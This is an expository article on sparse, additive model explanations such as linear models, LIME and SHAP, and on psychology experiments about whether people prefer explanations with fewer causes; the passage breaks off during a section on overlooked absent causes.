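# Human preference for sparse, linear explanations and its effect on which model explanations people accept

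## What are sparse and linear explanations of a model?

Explanations of machine-learning models are often short lists of factors with a number beside each. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant may learn that two missed payments counted heavily against them and a steady job counted slightly in their favour. Psychologists have found, mostly in studies unrelated to computers, that people tend to favour explanations with few causes and to expect one quantity to rise in a straight line with another. A list of weighted factors fits both tendencies. What such a list is and how software produces it partly determine whether that fit affects which explanations people accept, and whether accepting them leaves people better or worse off.

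### The linear model

A model is a function: numbers go in and a number comes out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as f, with an input x that consists of separate features (income, age, missed payments) and an output f(x) such as a score or a probability. They assume nothing about what happens in between, which may involve a neural network or several hundred decision trees. The linear model is a much simpler case:

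f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is a base value, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and each weight w is the amount that one more unit of its input adds to the output. That amount does not depend on the input's current value or on the values of the other inputs.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this invented formula:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

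An applicant with an income of 40,000, two missed payments and five years in the job scores 50 + 20 − 30 + 10 = 50. A third missed payment would lower the score to 35, which anyone can work out by hand without running the software. But if missed payments lowered the scores of poor applicants more than those of rich ones, a single weight for missed payments could not capture the difference. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

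Sparsity is separate from linearity: a linear model is sparse when few of its weights are non-zero. If the lender holds thirty facts about each applicant and gives twenty-seven of them a weight of zero, the model is sparse. A linear model can also have thousands of non-zero weights. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) gives the example of a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up evidence from thousands of words. A reader can still look up one word's weight and see what would happen without it, so linearity alone is enough to answer such "what if" questions. Predicting the program's whole output by hand is much easier when the list of weighted words is short.

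Some models are additive without being linear, because they give each input its own curve. Weld describes one that Rich Caruana and colleagues built to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The contribution of age is low and steady for young patients and climbs rapidly after 67, but a single weight for age could only represent this as a straight line. Among patients with cancer, the model predicts a higher risk for the younger ones, so it also has a term for age and cancer together. A doctor can easily inspect any one of the model's 56 components, but inspecting them all would take some patience.

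### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

A small linear model hardly needs a separate explanation, since its weights already show how it works. Most models in commercial use are harder to read. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). People usually rely on post hoc explanations for such models, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast this with interpretable models, whose designers make the decision logic explicit and small enough for a person to follow. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but point out that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version.

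The most familiar post hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) that builds attributions to be both sparse and linear. One of their examples was a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its verdict on one message, LIME goes through four steps:

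1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the message, each with a random selection of the words deleted.
2. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the output. It never looks inside the classifier.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is a width that the researcher sets.
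4. It fits a small linear model to the weighted copies. The inputs of this model are the presence or absence of each word, and it may use no more than K words.

The surviving words and their weights are the explanation. In this case, the classifier scored 94% on held-out messages, but the words it relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

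LIME's choice of explanation is the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is the family of possible explanations, g is one of them, and πₓ stands for the closeness weights from step 3. L, the fidelity loss, is the sum over all altered copies of the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, multiplied by each copy's closeness weight. Ω is a penalty on complexity, which for a linear explanation can be the number of non-zero weights. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it a hard limit, with no penalty up to K words and an infinite one beyond. Solving this exactly is impractical, so LIME first selects K words with lasso, a kind of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and then fits the words' weights by least squares.

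This mathematics does not determine what K should be. Ribeiro and colleagues used 10 in their simulated tests and 6 in a test where people recruited online chose between two classifiers, and they left the comparison of other values to future work. They argued that nobody could follow a prediction with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, which is hard to dispute. They also wrote that laymen "may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features", but cited no evidence for this. It is a reasonable guess about psychology, and they built it into the design of a widely known tool. They chose the linear form too, and acknowledged that a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the case in question may have no faithful linear explanation.

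*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which breaks an output down exactly into the model's average output plus a contribution from each feature. A feature's contribution is the change in the output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. SHAP has no complexity penalty, so any number of features can have a non-zero contribution, and the explanation is sparse only if someone chooses to show just the top few.

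If the three factors in the loan formula are unrelated to each other, and the average applicant earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has spent four years in the job, the average score is 58. SHAP gives our applicant +5 for income, −15 for missed payments and +2 for the job, which brings the total to 50. (LIME's weights need not add up in this way, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists this among LIME's limitations because it makes an explanation hard to check for completeness.) But the +5 is a contribution for one applicant and does not show how much another thousand of income would add. A SHAP list is therefore additive, but not quite linear in the sense of giving a fixed amount per unit.

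The list also includes the effects of interactions, but shows them as separate effects of each factor. Suppose a different lender deducts 20 points only when an applicant has both a low income and a missed payment. If we start with an applicant who has neither and add the factors one at a time, the score drops by 20 when we add the second factor, whichever it is. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor −10, the same result as if each factor lowered the score by 10 points on its own.

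In practice, the sparsity of these explanations varies a good deal. In a credit-risk model with seventeen features, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the top five carried 67.4% of the total SHAP attribution, so a list of five would have left out about a third. Reaching 80% took eight features. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements like this to choices within the methods, such as what to compare the case with and which altered inputs count as nearby.

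Feature attributions are common, but their use varies by field. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% said they had used feature attribution in a recent project, though this group was small and evidently interested in the subject. The Bank of England's survey of 118 firms is better evidence for finance. It found that 81% of the firms using AI applied some explanation method, most often general rankings of feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). Use varies more in medical research. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 review, counted 22 studies with a dedicated explanation method, 21 of which used SHAP. Their charts most often showed 20 features, which is not very sparse. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 45 studies used simple importance rankings and 9 used SHAP. Only 40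 of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* explained their models by any method.

LIME has become the less common tool in some of these fields, and the lifestyle and palliative-care reviews each include only one study that used it. It has remained more popular among people who work with language. Seven of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) had used it.

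### Fidelity, faithfulness and what people make of an explanation

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explanation's predictions match the model's. If a three-factor formula reaches the same decision as a lender's model for 95 applicants out of 100, its fidelity is 95%.

An explanation is faithful if it names what the model used. Suppose the lender's model relies on postcode, and the three-factor formula relies on income, which closely tracks postcode in this town. The formula will match nearly all the model's decisions but name the wrong factor. Some papers don't clearly separate fidelity from faithfulness. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, uses "high-fidelity" and "faithful" as synonyms. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat fidelity as one test of faithfulness. They explain that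 this test assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption the postcode example contradicts.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a more direct check. They trained classifiers that could use at most ten features for any one case, so they knew in advance which features a correct explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But these classifiers were sparse, and a sparse explanation leaves out the least when the model is sparse too.

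Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible even if the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its prediction. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If they are right, a reader's approval is evidence only of plausibility.

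Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious of the wrong answers, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

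Acceptance is a person's judgement that an explanation is good enough. Researchers measure it by choice, rating or stated trust. For example, a loan officer who sees a three-factor and a ten-factor explanation and files the three-factor one has accepted it. The officer might also find an explanation plausible but still want more detail before signing.

Overreliance is following a model's output when it is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations increased both trust and overreliance, while short or absent ones prevented overreliance but lowered trust. Short explanations therefore don't always cause more overreliance than detailed ones.

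### Three claims about people

The idea that people like sparse, linear explanations combines three claims: people prefer few causes, they expect linear relationships, and they accept model explanations of this form. Writers on AI often conflate these claims. Weld, for example, reports the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people preferred a one-clause explanation to a conjunction even when the conjunction was more probable, then immediately asks whether an AI system should offer simple, plausible but unlikely explanations. Lage and colleagues are more careful. They accept that machine-learning researchers can turn such findings into notions like sparsity, but insist that answering "how sparse?" requires tests with machine-learning explanations.

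The claim about causes concerns explanations of events. Someone who explains a fever and a rash by one disease instead of two names fewer causes and still accounts for both symptoms. But a five-item list from the credit-risk model is short because it omits twelve features, some of which affected the score. People who prefer the single-disease explanation may or may not also prefer the shortened list.

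The claim about straight lines is about how people learn, and its evidence comes from what they predict for new values after studying some examples. They need not be given an explanation. The claim also does not cover interactions between variables. A person can expect the risk of illness to rise steadily with age and still expect age to matter more for smokers, but a linear explanation cannot represent that interaction.

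Only people's reactions to explanations of AI systems can support the claim that a preference for sparse, linear explanations affects which ones they accept. Even then, people may accept an explanation for other reasons. A loan officer may accept a short list of weights because it is quick to read, because it agrees with what the officer already believed about the applicant, or because the software offers no other kind.

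## Do people prefer explanations with fewer causes?

Most of the evidence that people prefer few causes comes from experiments in which participants diagnose a sick alien. Researchers used aliens to avoid a problem in earlier work. Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) described a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People rated pregnancy as a better explanation than mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus together. But three conditions at once are usually less likely than one, so these people may have been judging probability without caring how many causes there were. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, calculated from the participants' own estimates that the longer explanation was less probable in every case, and set out to separate the effect of probability from that of the number of causes.

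### The alien-disease task

Lombrozo asked students at an elite university to imagine that they were doctors on the planet Zorg. Their patient, Treda, had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels, and nothing else causes either symptom. Participants picked the "most satisfying explanation" from six options, each disease alone and each pair of diseases. Because Lombrozo had invented the diseases, participants couldn't use medical knowledge to choose.

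In Experiment 1, one group of participants wasn't told how common the diseases were, and 96% of them chose the single disease over the pair. When Lombrozo asked why, 39% of those who chose it said that one disease was more likely than two, another 39% said that one was enough to account for both symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity. The first reason is sound if the diseases are about equally common. For example, if each independently affects 50 of Zorg's 750 aliens, one alien in 15 has Tritchet's syndrome, but only one in 225 has both of the other diseases. This result alone therefore doesn't show that people care about the number of causes in itself.

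In Experiment 2, Lombrozo told 144 new participants how many aliens had each disease, using eight sets of figures with 18 participants for each. In one set, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 225 had the second disease and 210 had the third. The chance of having both the second and third is 225/750 × 210/750 = 0.084, or about 63 aliens in 750, so the pair is slightly more common than the single disease. In the most extreme set, 610 and 620 aliens had the second and third diseases. About 504 would then have both, ten times as many as had the single disease.

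Over all eight sets, 71% of participants chose the single disease. The share fell as the pair became more probable, but even at ten to one against, 39% still chose it. To measure the bias, Lombrozo fitted a curve of this form to the choices:

log odds of choosing one disease = a + b × log [ P(one disease) / P(two diseases) ]

If the group's choices matched the probabilities, a would be 0 and b would be 1. If participants gave the probabilities too little weight, b would be below 1. If they favoured the single disease from the start, a would be above 0. The fitted b was 0.80, not significantly different from 1, but a was 1.31. Since e to the power 1.31 is about 3.7, participants behaved as if the single disease were roughly four times as likely as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) before they considered the figures. This is a prior probability of about 79% for the single disease.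 The table compares the choices at five of the eight odds with those expected from the odds alone and those expected from the odds plus a fourfold initial preference for the single disease.

| Odds, one disease : two diseases | Predicted from the odds alone | Predicted with a fourfold head start | Chose one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
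| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Each row is based on 18 people, so a ten-point gap is about two people. The fourfold figure describes the group, and no participant reported such a belief. It depends on the assumption that people choose each explanation roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, which is called probability matching. A group could produce much the same percentages if some people always picked the likelier explanation and others always picked the single disease.

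Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the result. A separate problem that needed the same multiplication was solved by 69% of participants, and solving it was almost unrelated to which explanation they chose. About 12% of participants may have misread the statement that a disease "never" causes spots as meaning that it prevents them. Excluding these participants lowers the estimated prior only from 79% to 76%.

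Experiment 3 replaced the written figures with pictures. For each disease, 108 participants watched ten screens showing a total of 75 aliens, some with a visible sign of infection. They then chose an explanation and estimated how common each disease was. When the odds were ten to one against a single disease, 41% still chose it, close to the earlier result, but the prior estimated across all the odds was lower, at 68%.

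The estimates were accurate on the whole, except that some participants overestimated how common the single disease was. In every condition, about 7% of the aliens had it. When the pair was twice as likely, participants who chose the pair estimated 8% on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated 19%. At ten to one, the averages were 10% and 29%. Only about 11 people chose the single disease at those odds, and the difference was not significant in that condition alone, but it was clearly significant when Lombrozo analysed the two conditions together. Estimates for the other two diseases showed no such pattern. Lombrozo concluded that committing to an unlikely explanation had made people think its cause was more common. It is also possible that people chose the single disease because they misremembered it as common.

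Experiment 4 showed a limit to the preference. Lombrozo made the pair of diseases about one and a half times as likely as the single disease, and told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases. This group could see that 73 aliens had both of the diseases in question, while 50 had the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in Experiment 2. Another group did not get the figures for pairs, but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In that group 46% chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61%. So most people chose the more probable explanation when they could see that it was more probable, but many chose the simpler one when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. Lombrozo points out that people outside the laboratory often lack figures for combinations of causes.

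### Which causes people count

Causes are easy to count in Lombrozo's Zorg task because no disease causes another, but in ordinary explanations one cause often produces another. Suppose someone is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. Adding that depression caused both raises the number of causes from two to three, but reduces the number of unexplained causes from two to one. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, call the total number of causes node simplicity and the number of unexplained causes root simplicity. They designed tasks in which the two counts favour different answers.

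One group read that Tritchet's and Morad's diseases together cause Treda's symptoms, and that Hummel's disease can cause both of them. Participants could say that Treda had all three diseases, with Hummel's causing the other two, or that Treda had only Tritchet's and Morad's, which developed independently. Most (83%) chose the explanation with three diseases, which has more causes but only one unexplained cause. A comparison group read that Hummel's could cause Tritchet's, which caused the symptoms by itself. Both explanations then had one unexplained cause, and 44% chose the one that included Hummel's. If people preferred explanations with the fewest causes, both groups should have favoured the shorter one.

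This experiment had only 36 participants after exclusions, and they had no information about probability. They may have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together unless something causes both. In a larger experiment, 291 participants first saw 120 aliens, each with a row of boxes showing which diseases it had, so they could see how often the combinations occurred. When the version with two independent diseases was twice as common as the version with three, 69% of people chose the three-disease version, compared with the 33% expected from probability matching. Across all the odds, the estimated prior in favour of the explanation with one unexplained cause was also 69%, within the range Lombrozo had found. In the comparison group, where neither version had fewer unexplained causes, people's choices followed the frequencies.

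Pacer and Lombrozo's third experiment tested whether choosing an explanation contributes to the distorted estimates, a question Lombrozo's original design had left open. Some of the 168 participants estimated the frequencies before hearing about Treda, and the rest did so afterwards. Among people who chose the explanation with one unexplained cause when the data did not favour it, those who explained first made larger errors in its favour, so choosing an explanation does contribute to the distortion.

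A fourth experiment kept the odds at two to one against the three-disease version, but varied how reliably Hummel's disease led to the other two. More people chose that version when the link was more reliable, though 52.5% chose it even when the link was very weak. So people respond to how strongly a cause produces its effects as well as to the number of unexplained causes.

There are two reasons for some caution about these experiments. Between 43% and 57% of the people recruited for each one passed the comprehension checks, although the results were similar when Pacer and Lombrozo relaxed the checks. Some participants may also have disliked the shorter explanation because it stated outright that Treda did not have Hummel's disease. At most 11% of participants in any experiment mentioned simplicity when they justified their choices, so people probably don't knowingly apply a rule when they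 choose.

The difference between the two counts matters for lists of weighted factors. Such a list usually doesn't explain where its factors come from, so a list of ten factors has ten causes, all unexplained. A longer explanation that traced several missed payments and a falling income to the loss of a job would have fewer unexplained causes. If the results carry over to such cases, some people would prefer it to a shorter list.

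### Children and adults with the same toy

In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) adapted the task for children of about four and five. They showed each child a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter then knocked over a bag of chips beside the toy, apparently by accident, and the light and fan both came on. The child heard that one or two chips had fallen in, but could not see them, and had to say which chips they were.

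The researchers varied how likely each explanation was by changing the number of red and green chips in the bag. When a blue chip and a red-green pair were equally likely, 8 of 16 children said a blue chip had fallen in and only one named the red-green pair. (The other seven gave different answers, such as a blue chip and a red one.) When the pair was six times as likely, 10 of 16 named the pair, but 5 still said a blue chip. A second experiment used a mechanical claw, which was first shown to pick up one chip as often as two. When the pair was again six times as likely, 6 of 20 children still gave the single-chip answer. The children thus considered both probability and the number of causes, as Lombrozo's students had. The effect was not very robust, though, because more than half the children repeated their first answer when they did the task a second time at different odds.

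Children's preference for simpler explanations may also depend on their age and the task. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, Walker and colleagues found that five-year-olds favoured the simpler explanation more strongly if an adult prompted them to explain what they saw. Prompting had no such effect on four-year-olds or six-year-olds.

The adult results in Bonawitz and Lombrozo's first experiment are harder to reconcile with a preference for fewer causes. Of 64 adults, 52 named the red-green pair. Even when the two explanations were equally likely, 10 of 16 named the pair, so there was no sign of a preference for one cause. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that adults could work out the probabilities in this task and so did not need to rely on simplicity. That is possible, but most of the students in the 2007 study could also do the relevant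 arithmetic, and they still favoured the single disease.

### Everyday questions and longer answers

In a 2017 study, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues used explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain accounts of complicated things. They took eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each, and had 235 people rate one answer apiece. Answers that seemed more complex to readers also got higher ratings for quality (a correlation of 0.49 over the 24 answers), although the researchers had expected simpler answers to do better. The researchers then diagrammed the causes in each answer and counted those that the answer left unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo had found that people try to keep a similar count low, but here the answers with more unexplained causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64).

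These answers differed in many other ways. Longer and better-written answers also got higher ratings, and after the researchers controlled for both, the correlation with the number of unexplained causes fell to 0.43 and was no longer significant. So they ran a more controlled experiment with 90 people and six questions. One question was why China's population was still growing after decades of the one-child policy. Some participants read that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Others read that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could pay the fine for a second child. A third group read both answers joined. Over the six questions, 75 participants gave higher average ratings to the joined answers than to the single ones. On each question, the joined answer scored above the average of its two parts, but it scored significantly higher than the better-rated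 part on only three.

A joined answer includes everything in the shorter answer and adds to it, whereas a pair of alien diseases replaces the single disease. Adding a claim can never make an answer more probable, so people who wanted the answer most likely to be true would not have preferred the joined one. Those who did prefer it seem to have taken the stated causes as true and judged how well they explained the event. At least one of these causes was false. An answer said that China's population was growing partly because fewer people were dying, but the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

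Zemla's comparison resembles the choice between a three-factor and a ten-factor account of a loan decision more closely than Lombrozo's does, because the ten-factor list, like Zemla's longer explanations, contains the shorter one. The resemblance is only partial, because the answers about China gave two or three causes in ordinary prose, without weights.

Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*, looked for a feature of everyday explanations that might produce the difference. The alien-disease task includes no mechanisms, or accounts of how a cause brings about its effect. Participants learn that Tritchet's syndrome causes purple spots, but not how. In five experiments, people's preference for fewer causes was weaker when explanations included mechanisms. The researchers argue that people often judge competing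 explanations by how likely they are to be correct, but that mechanisms let people judge how much they understand, and an explanation with more causes can include more mechanisms.

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, reconciled the results differently. They suggested that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. Alien symptoms are simple and China's population is complicated, so both findings could be right. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year. Some read one detail about the university's success and others read three. Those who read three expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale). They found a similar difference when they kept the number of details at two but mixed good news with bad (5.67 against 5.15).

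These are expectations about explanations that people had not yet seen. When 201 other people wrote their own explanations, they wrote more for the events with three details (about 31 words against 26), and independent raters judged these explanations more complex. But people mostly elaborated on their causes rather than adding new ones, and the average number of causes hardly changed (1.29 against 1.26).

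The study in which 523 people rated explanations is the most direct test of complexity matching, and it supports the idea only in part. For each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale, satisfaction on a nine-point scale rose by 0.52 points for explanations of complex events and by 0.24 points for explanations of simple events. People therefore preferred more complex explanations even for simple events, though less strongly. Lim and Oppenheimer describe this as a general preference for complexity combined with a preference for matching. That combination can't explain why 96% of Lombrozo's students chose one disease. The explanations tended to name one or two causes whatever their rated complexity, so this study can't show how people react to additional causes.

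### When causes do not guarantee their effects

The diseases in Lombrozo's task always produce their symptoms. This has a consequence that is easiest to see in Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. If A is the single disease and B and C are the pair, then:

P(A | symptoms) / P(B and C | symptoms) = [ P(A) / P(B and C) ] × [ P(symptoms | A) / P(symptoms | B and C) ]

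The first fraction on the right compares how likely the explanations were before anyone saw the symptoms. The second compares how well they fit the symptoms. If the diseases always cause their symptoms, the second fraction is 1, so only the first can favour either explanation. In real cases, a cold may cause sneezing without a stomach ache, so adding a second illness may fit the symptoms much better.

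*Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) argues that people use the number of causes as a rough guide to an explanation's prior probability, which they think is higher with fewer causes, and to its fit, which they think is better with more. The first study told 71 participants about elves with invented diseases that "can cause" various symptoms, without saying how common the diseases were or how often they caused the symptoms. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have a single disease or a pair of diseases. On a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the pair), the average was −2.19. Another group judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms. Their average was 1.41, in favour of the pair.

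Their second study again asked people to choose an explanation, using 66 participants and the same scale. When diseases always caused their symptoms, people strongly favoured the single disease, with an average of −3.81. In another version, each disease in the pair caused its symptom 90% of the time, and the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time (about 90% × 90%), so both explanations fitted the symptoms about equally well. The average moved to −3.00, and to about −2.5 when the diseases were less reliable. Uncertainty about the effects weakened the preference for one cause but did not come close to reversing it.

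In further studies, Johnson and colleagues found that people preferred simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. That fits Zemla's results on everyday explanations, since his questions included several about law, history and social policy. His participants also expected several causes before they read any answers. When asked how many reasons a good answer should include, they gave average ratings from 3.8 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale, depending on the question.

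The preference for fewer causes can reverse, however, depending on how the causes combine. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation in one of three arrangements. The preference for one cause was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain, as in the alien-disease task. It was modest when there was one effect and the complex explanation's two causes could produce it only together, as when a fire needs both a gas leak and a spark. When either cause was enough by itself, people preferred the explanation with two. For example, a lack of water or a hard frost could each kill a plant, and with both, its death seems almost certain.

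When Liquin and Lombrozo also stated the probabilities of the two explanations and made them equal, the preference for one cause weakened, and the preference for two sometimes became a preference for one. Both preferences therefore seem to come partly from what people assume about probability when they aren't told it. *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* (Neuroscience News) reports similar results from a larger set of seven experiments, with 2,820 participants in all. People preferred simple explanations when they had no statistics on how common or reliable the causes were. When they had those statistics, the preference often shrank and sometimes reversed.

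### What the differences in task settle

These results conflict less than they seem to. People most strongly prefer fewer causes when they have to infer which of two competing explanations is true, both explanations fully account for the same separate effects, and they don't know how common the combinations are. They tend to like additional causes that extend an explanation instead of replacing it, or that make the event seem more certain to happen. *Inside Ockham's Razor* similarly notes that experiments in which people prefer complex explanations typically use different tasks and materials.

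Familiarity may also matter. *The Allure of Simplicity* reports that, in experiments with 1,312 people, merely labelling an explanation "simplest" could sway choices beyond what the probabilities justified, but people resisted this better when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical. The everyday studies use familiar topics, but they also differ from the alien-disease task in other ways. Their answers contain mechanisms, their longer answers often include the shorter ones, and their participants rate quality instead of picking a diagnosis. It is therefore hard to tell which difference matters most. Liquin and Lombrozo's comparison is more informative here because they varied the arrangement of causes within a single study.

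Differences in task do not explain all of the conflicting results. Johnson and colleagues found that people expect two diseases to fit the symptoms better than one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found the opposite in 2022 with very similar scenarios and questions. In the supplementary materials for *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, they call the discrepancy unexpected and describe a further study to test whether small differences in wording caused it.

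Studies also conflict over prior probabilities, which matters more because Lombrozo's account of the preference depends on them. Both Lombrozo and Johnson and colleagues concluded that people give simple explanations too high a prior. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, a more recent preprint, reports that people made arithmetic mistakes that biased their estimates of the priors towards complex explanations. Some participants still favoured the simpler explanation when they judged the final probabilities. But this bias disappeared when the researchers made the description of the complex explanation easier to take in, or when participants had seen several similar scenarios, even though the number of causes stayed the same.

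## Why do people favour simple explanations, and are they right to?

Preferring simple explanations is sometimes good reasoning, since a patient's symptoms are usually more likely to come from one rare disease than from two. Simple explanations also have an advantage that does not depend on how common the causes are, because a complex hypothesis that could fit almost any result gains little support from fitting the one that occurred.

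### The cost of flexibility

Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, illustrate the argument with a coin that lands heads four times in ten tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which gives this result a probability of 0.21. A more flexible hypothesis says only that the chance of heads is n/10, where n could equally well be any whole number from 1 to 8. This looks better at first, because setting n to 4 raises the probability to 0.25. But the hypothesis did not specify n in advance, so a fair test has to average over all the values it allowed:

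P(data | hypothesis) = sum over settings of P(setting | hypothesis) × P(data | setting)

The eight settings give probabilities of about 0.01, 0.09, 0.20, 0.25, 0.21, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.11. If the two hypotheses were equally plausible before the tosses, the fair coin is now nearly twice as likely. Allowing n to be 9 or 10 as well would lower the average to 0.09, because those settings fit the result very badly. This automatic penalty is called the Bayesian Occam's razor. It depends on both the number of adjustable quantities in a hypothesis and the number of values they can take.

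More data can outweigh the penalty. If the coin landed heads 80 times in 200 tosses, the flexible hypothesis would be about seven times as likely as the fair coin, because its one good setting would now fit the results much better.

Blanchard and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason this way. In their first experiment, 178 people imagined studying two equally common frog-like species on another planet, velmos and zorgits. They read that half of velmos have no red spots, a quarter have one and a quarter have two. One group read that zorgits always have two spots, another that they have from one to four, and a third that they have from one to 100, with every number equally likely. All were told that young animals have as many spots as their mother. They then heard about a mother and her two young, all with two spots, and had to decide which species the animals were.

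The probability of two spots is 0.25 for one species, velmos, and 1, 0.25 or 0.01 for the other, zorgits, depending on the participant group. Participants rated the two species on a six-point scale, with low numbers favouring velmos, and the three groups averaged 4.62, 3.95 and 2.55, respectively. Participants favoured the zorgit hypothesis less as it became more flexible. Ratings differed little between asking which species was more likely and asking which was the better explanation.

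The sums in that experiment are easy, and 31% of participants mentioned precise numbers when they justified their choice. The second experiment, with 180 people, involved much harder sums. Some children took 99 bags of M&Ms and 99 bags of Skittles at random from one of two Halloween pumpkins. Mrs Miller's pumpkin always holds 160 bags of M&Ms and 140 of Skittles. Mr Miller's holds 100 of each in one version, while in the other two a computer picks both numbers at random, either from 91 to 100 or from 1 to 100. If the computer picked 99 twice, his pumpkin would match the children's haul exactly. But when it could pick any numbers from 1 to 100, this was so unlikely that the odds favoured Mrs Miller by 104 to 1. Across the three versions, the average rating again moved towards the less flexible hypothesis, from 4.34 to 3.39 to 2.51.

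People adjusted in the right direction, but not by enough. At 104 to 1, a good statistician would call Mrs Miller's pumpkin "much more likely", which scores 1 on the scale, while the average answer fell between "moderately" and "slightly". Few participants could say what they were doing, and only 6% in the first experiment and 11% in the second mentioned anything related to flexibility. Both experiments excluded more than a quarter of recruits for failing a comprehension check. Participants also knew exactly which values each hypothesis allowed. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people may need rougher guides when competing hypotheses involve quite different mechanisms.

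This argument cannot explain the alien-disease results, in which Lombrozo found roughly a fourfold initial preference for a single disease. Both explanations in that task guaranteed the symptoms, so there was no reason to penalise either for being flexible.

### Ignoring absent causes

Some of the unexplained preference may arise because people tend to overlook the causes that an explanation rules out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this idea in *Inside Ockham's Razor*. One of their examples is an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems, worn gears always make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction always makes it skip hours. The simple explanation is that the clock has misplaced spring-plugs and neither of the other faults. The complex one is that it has worn gears and a winding malfunction, but no misplaced spring-plugs.

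Suppose the three faults are unrelated and equally common. The table shows how probable each explanation is before anyone examines the clock. Since both explanations guarantee the two problems, finding those problems doesn't change the odds of one explanation relative to the other.

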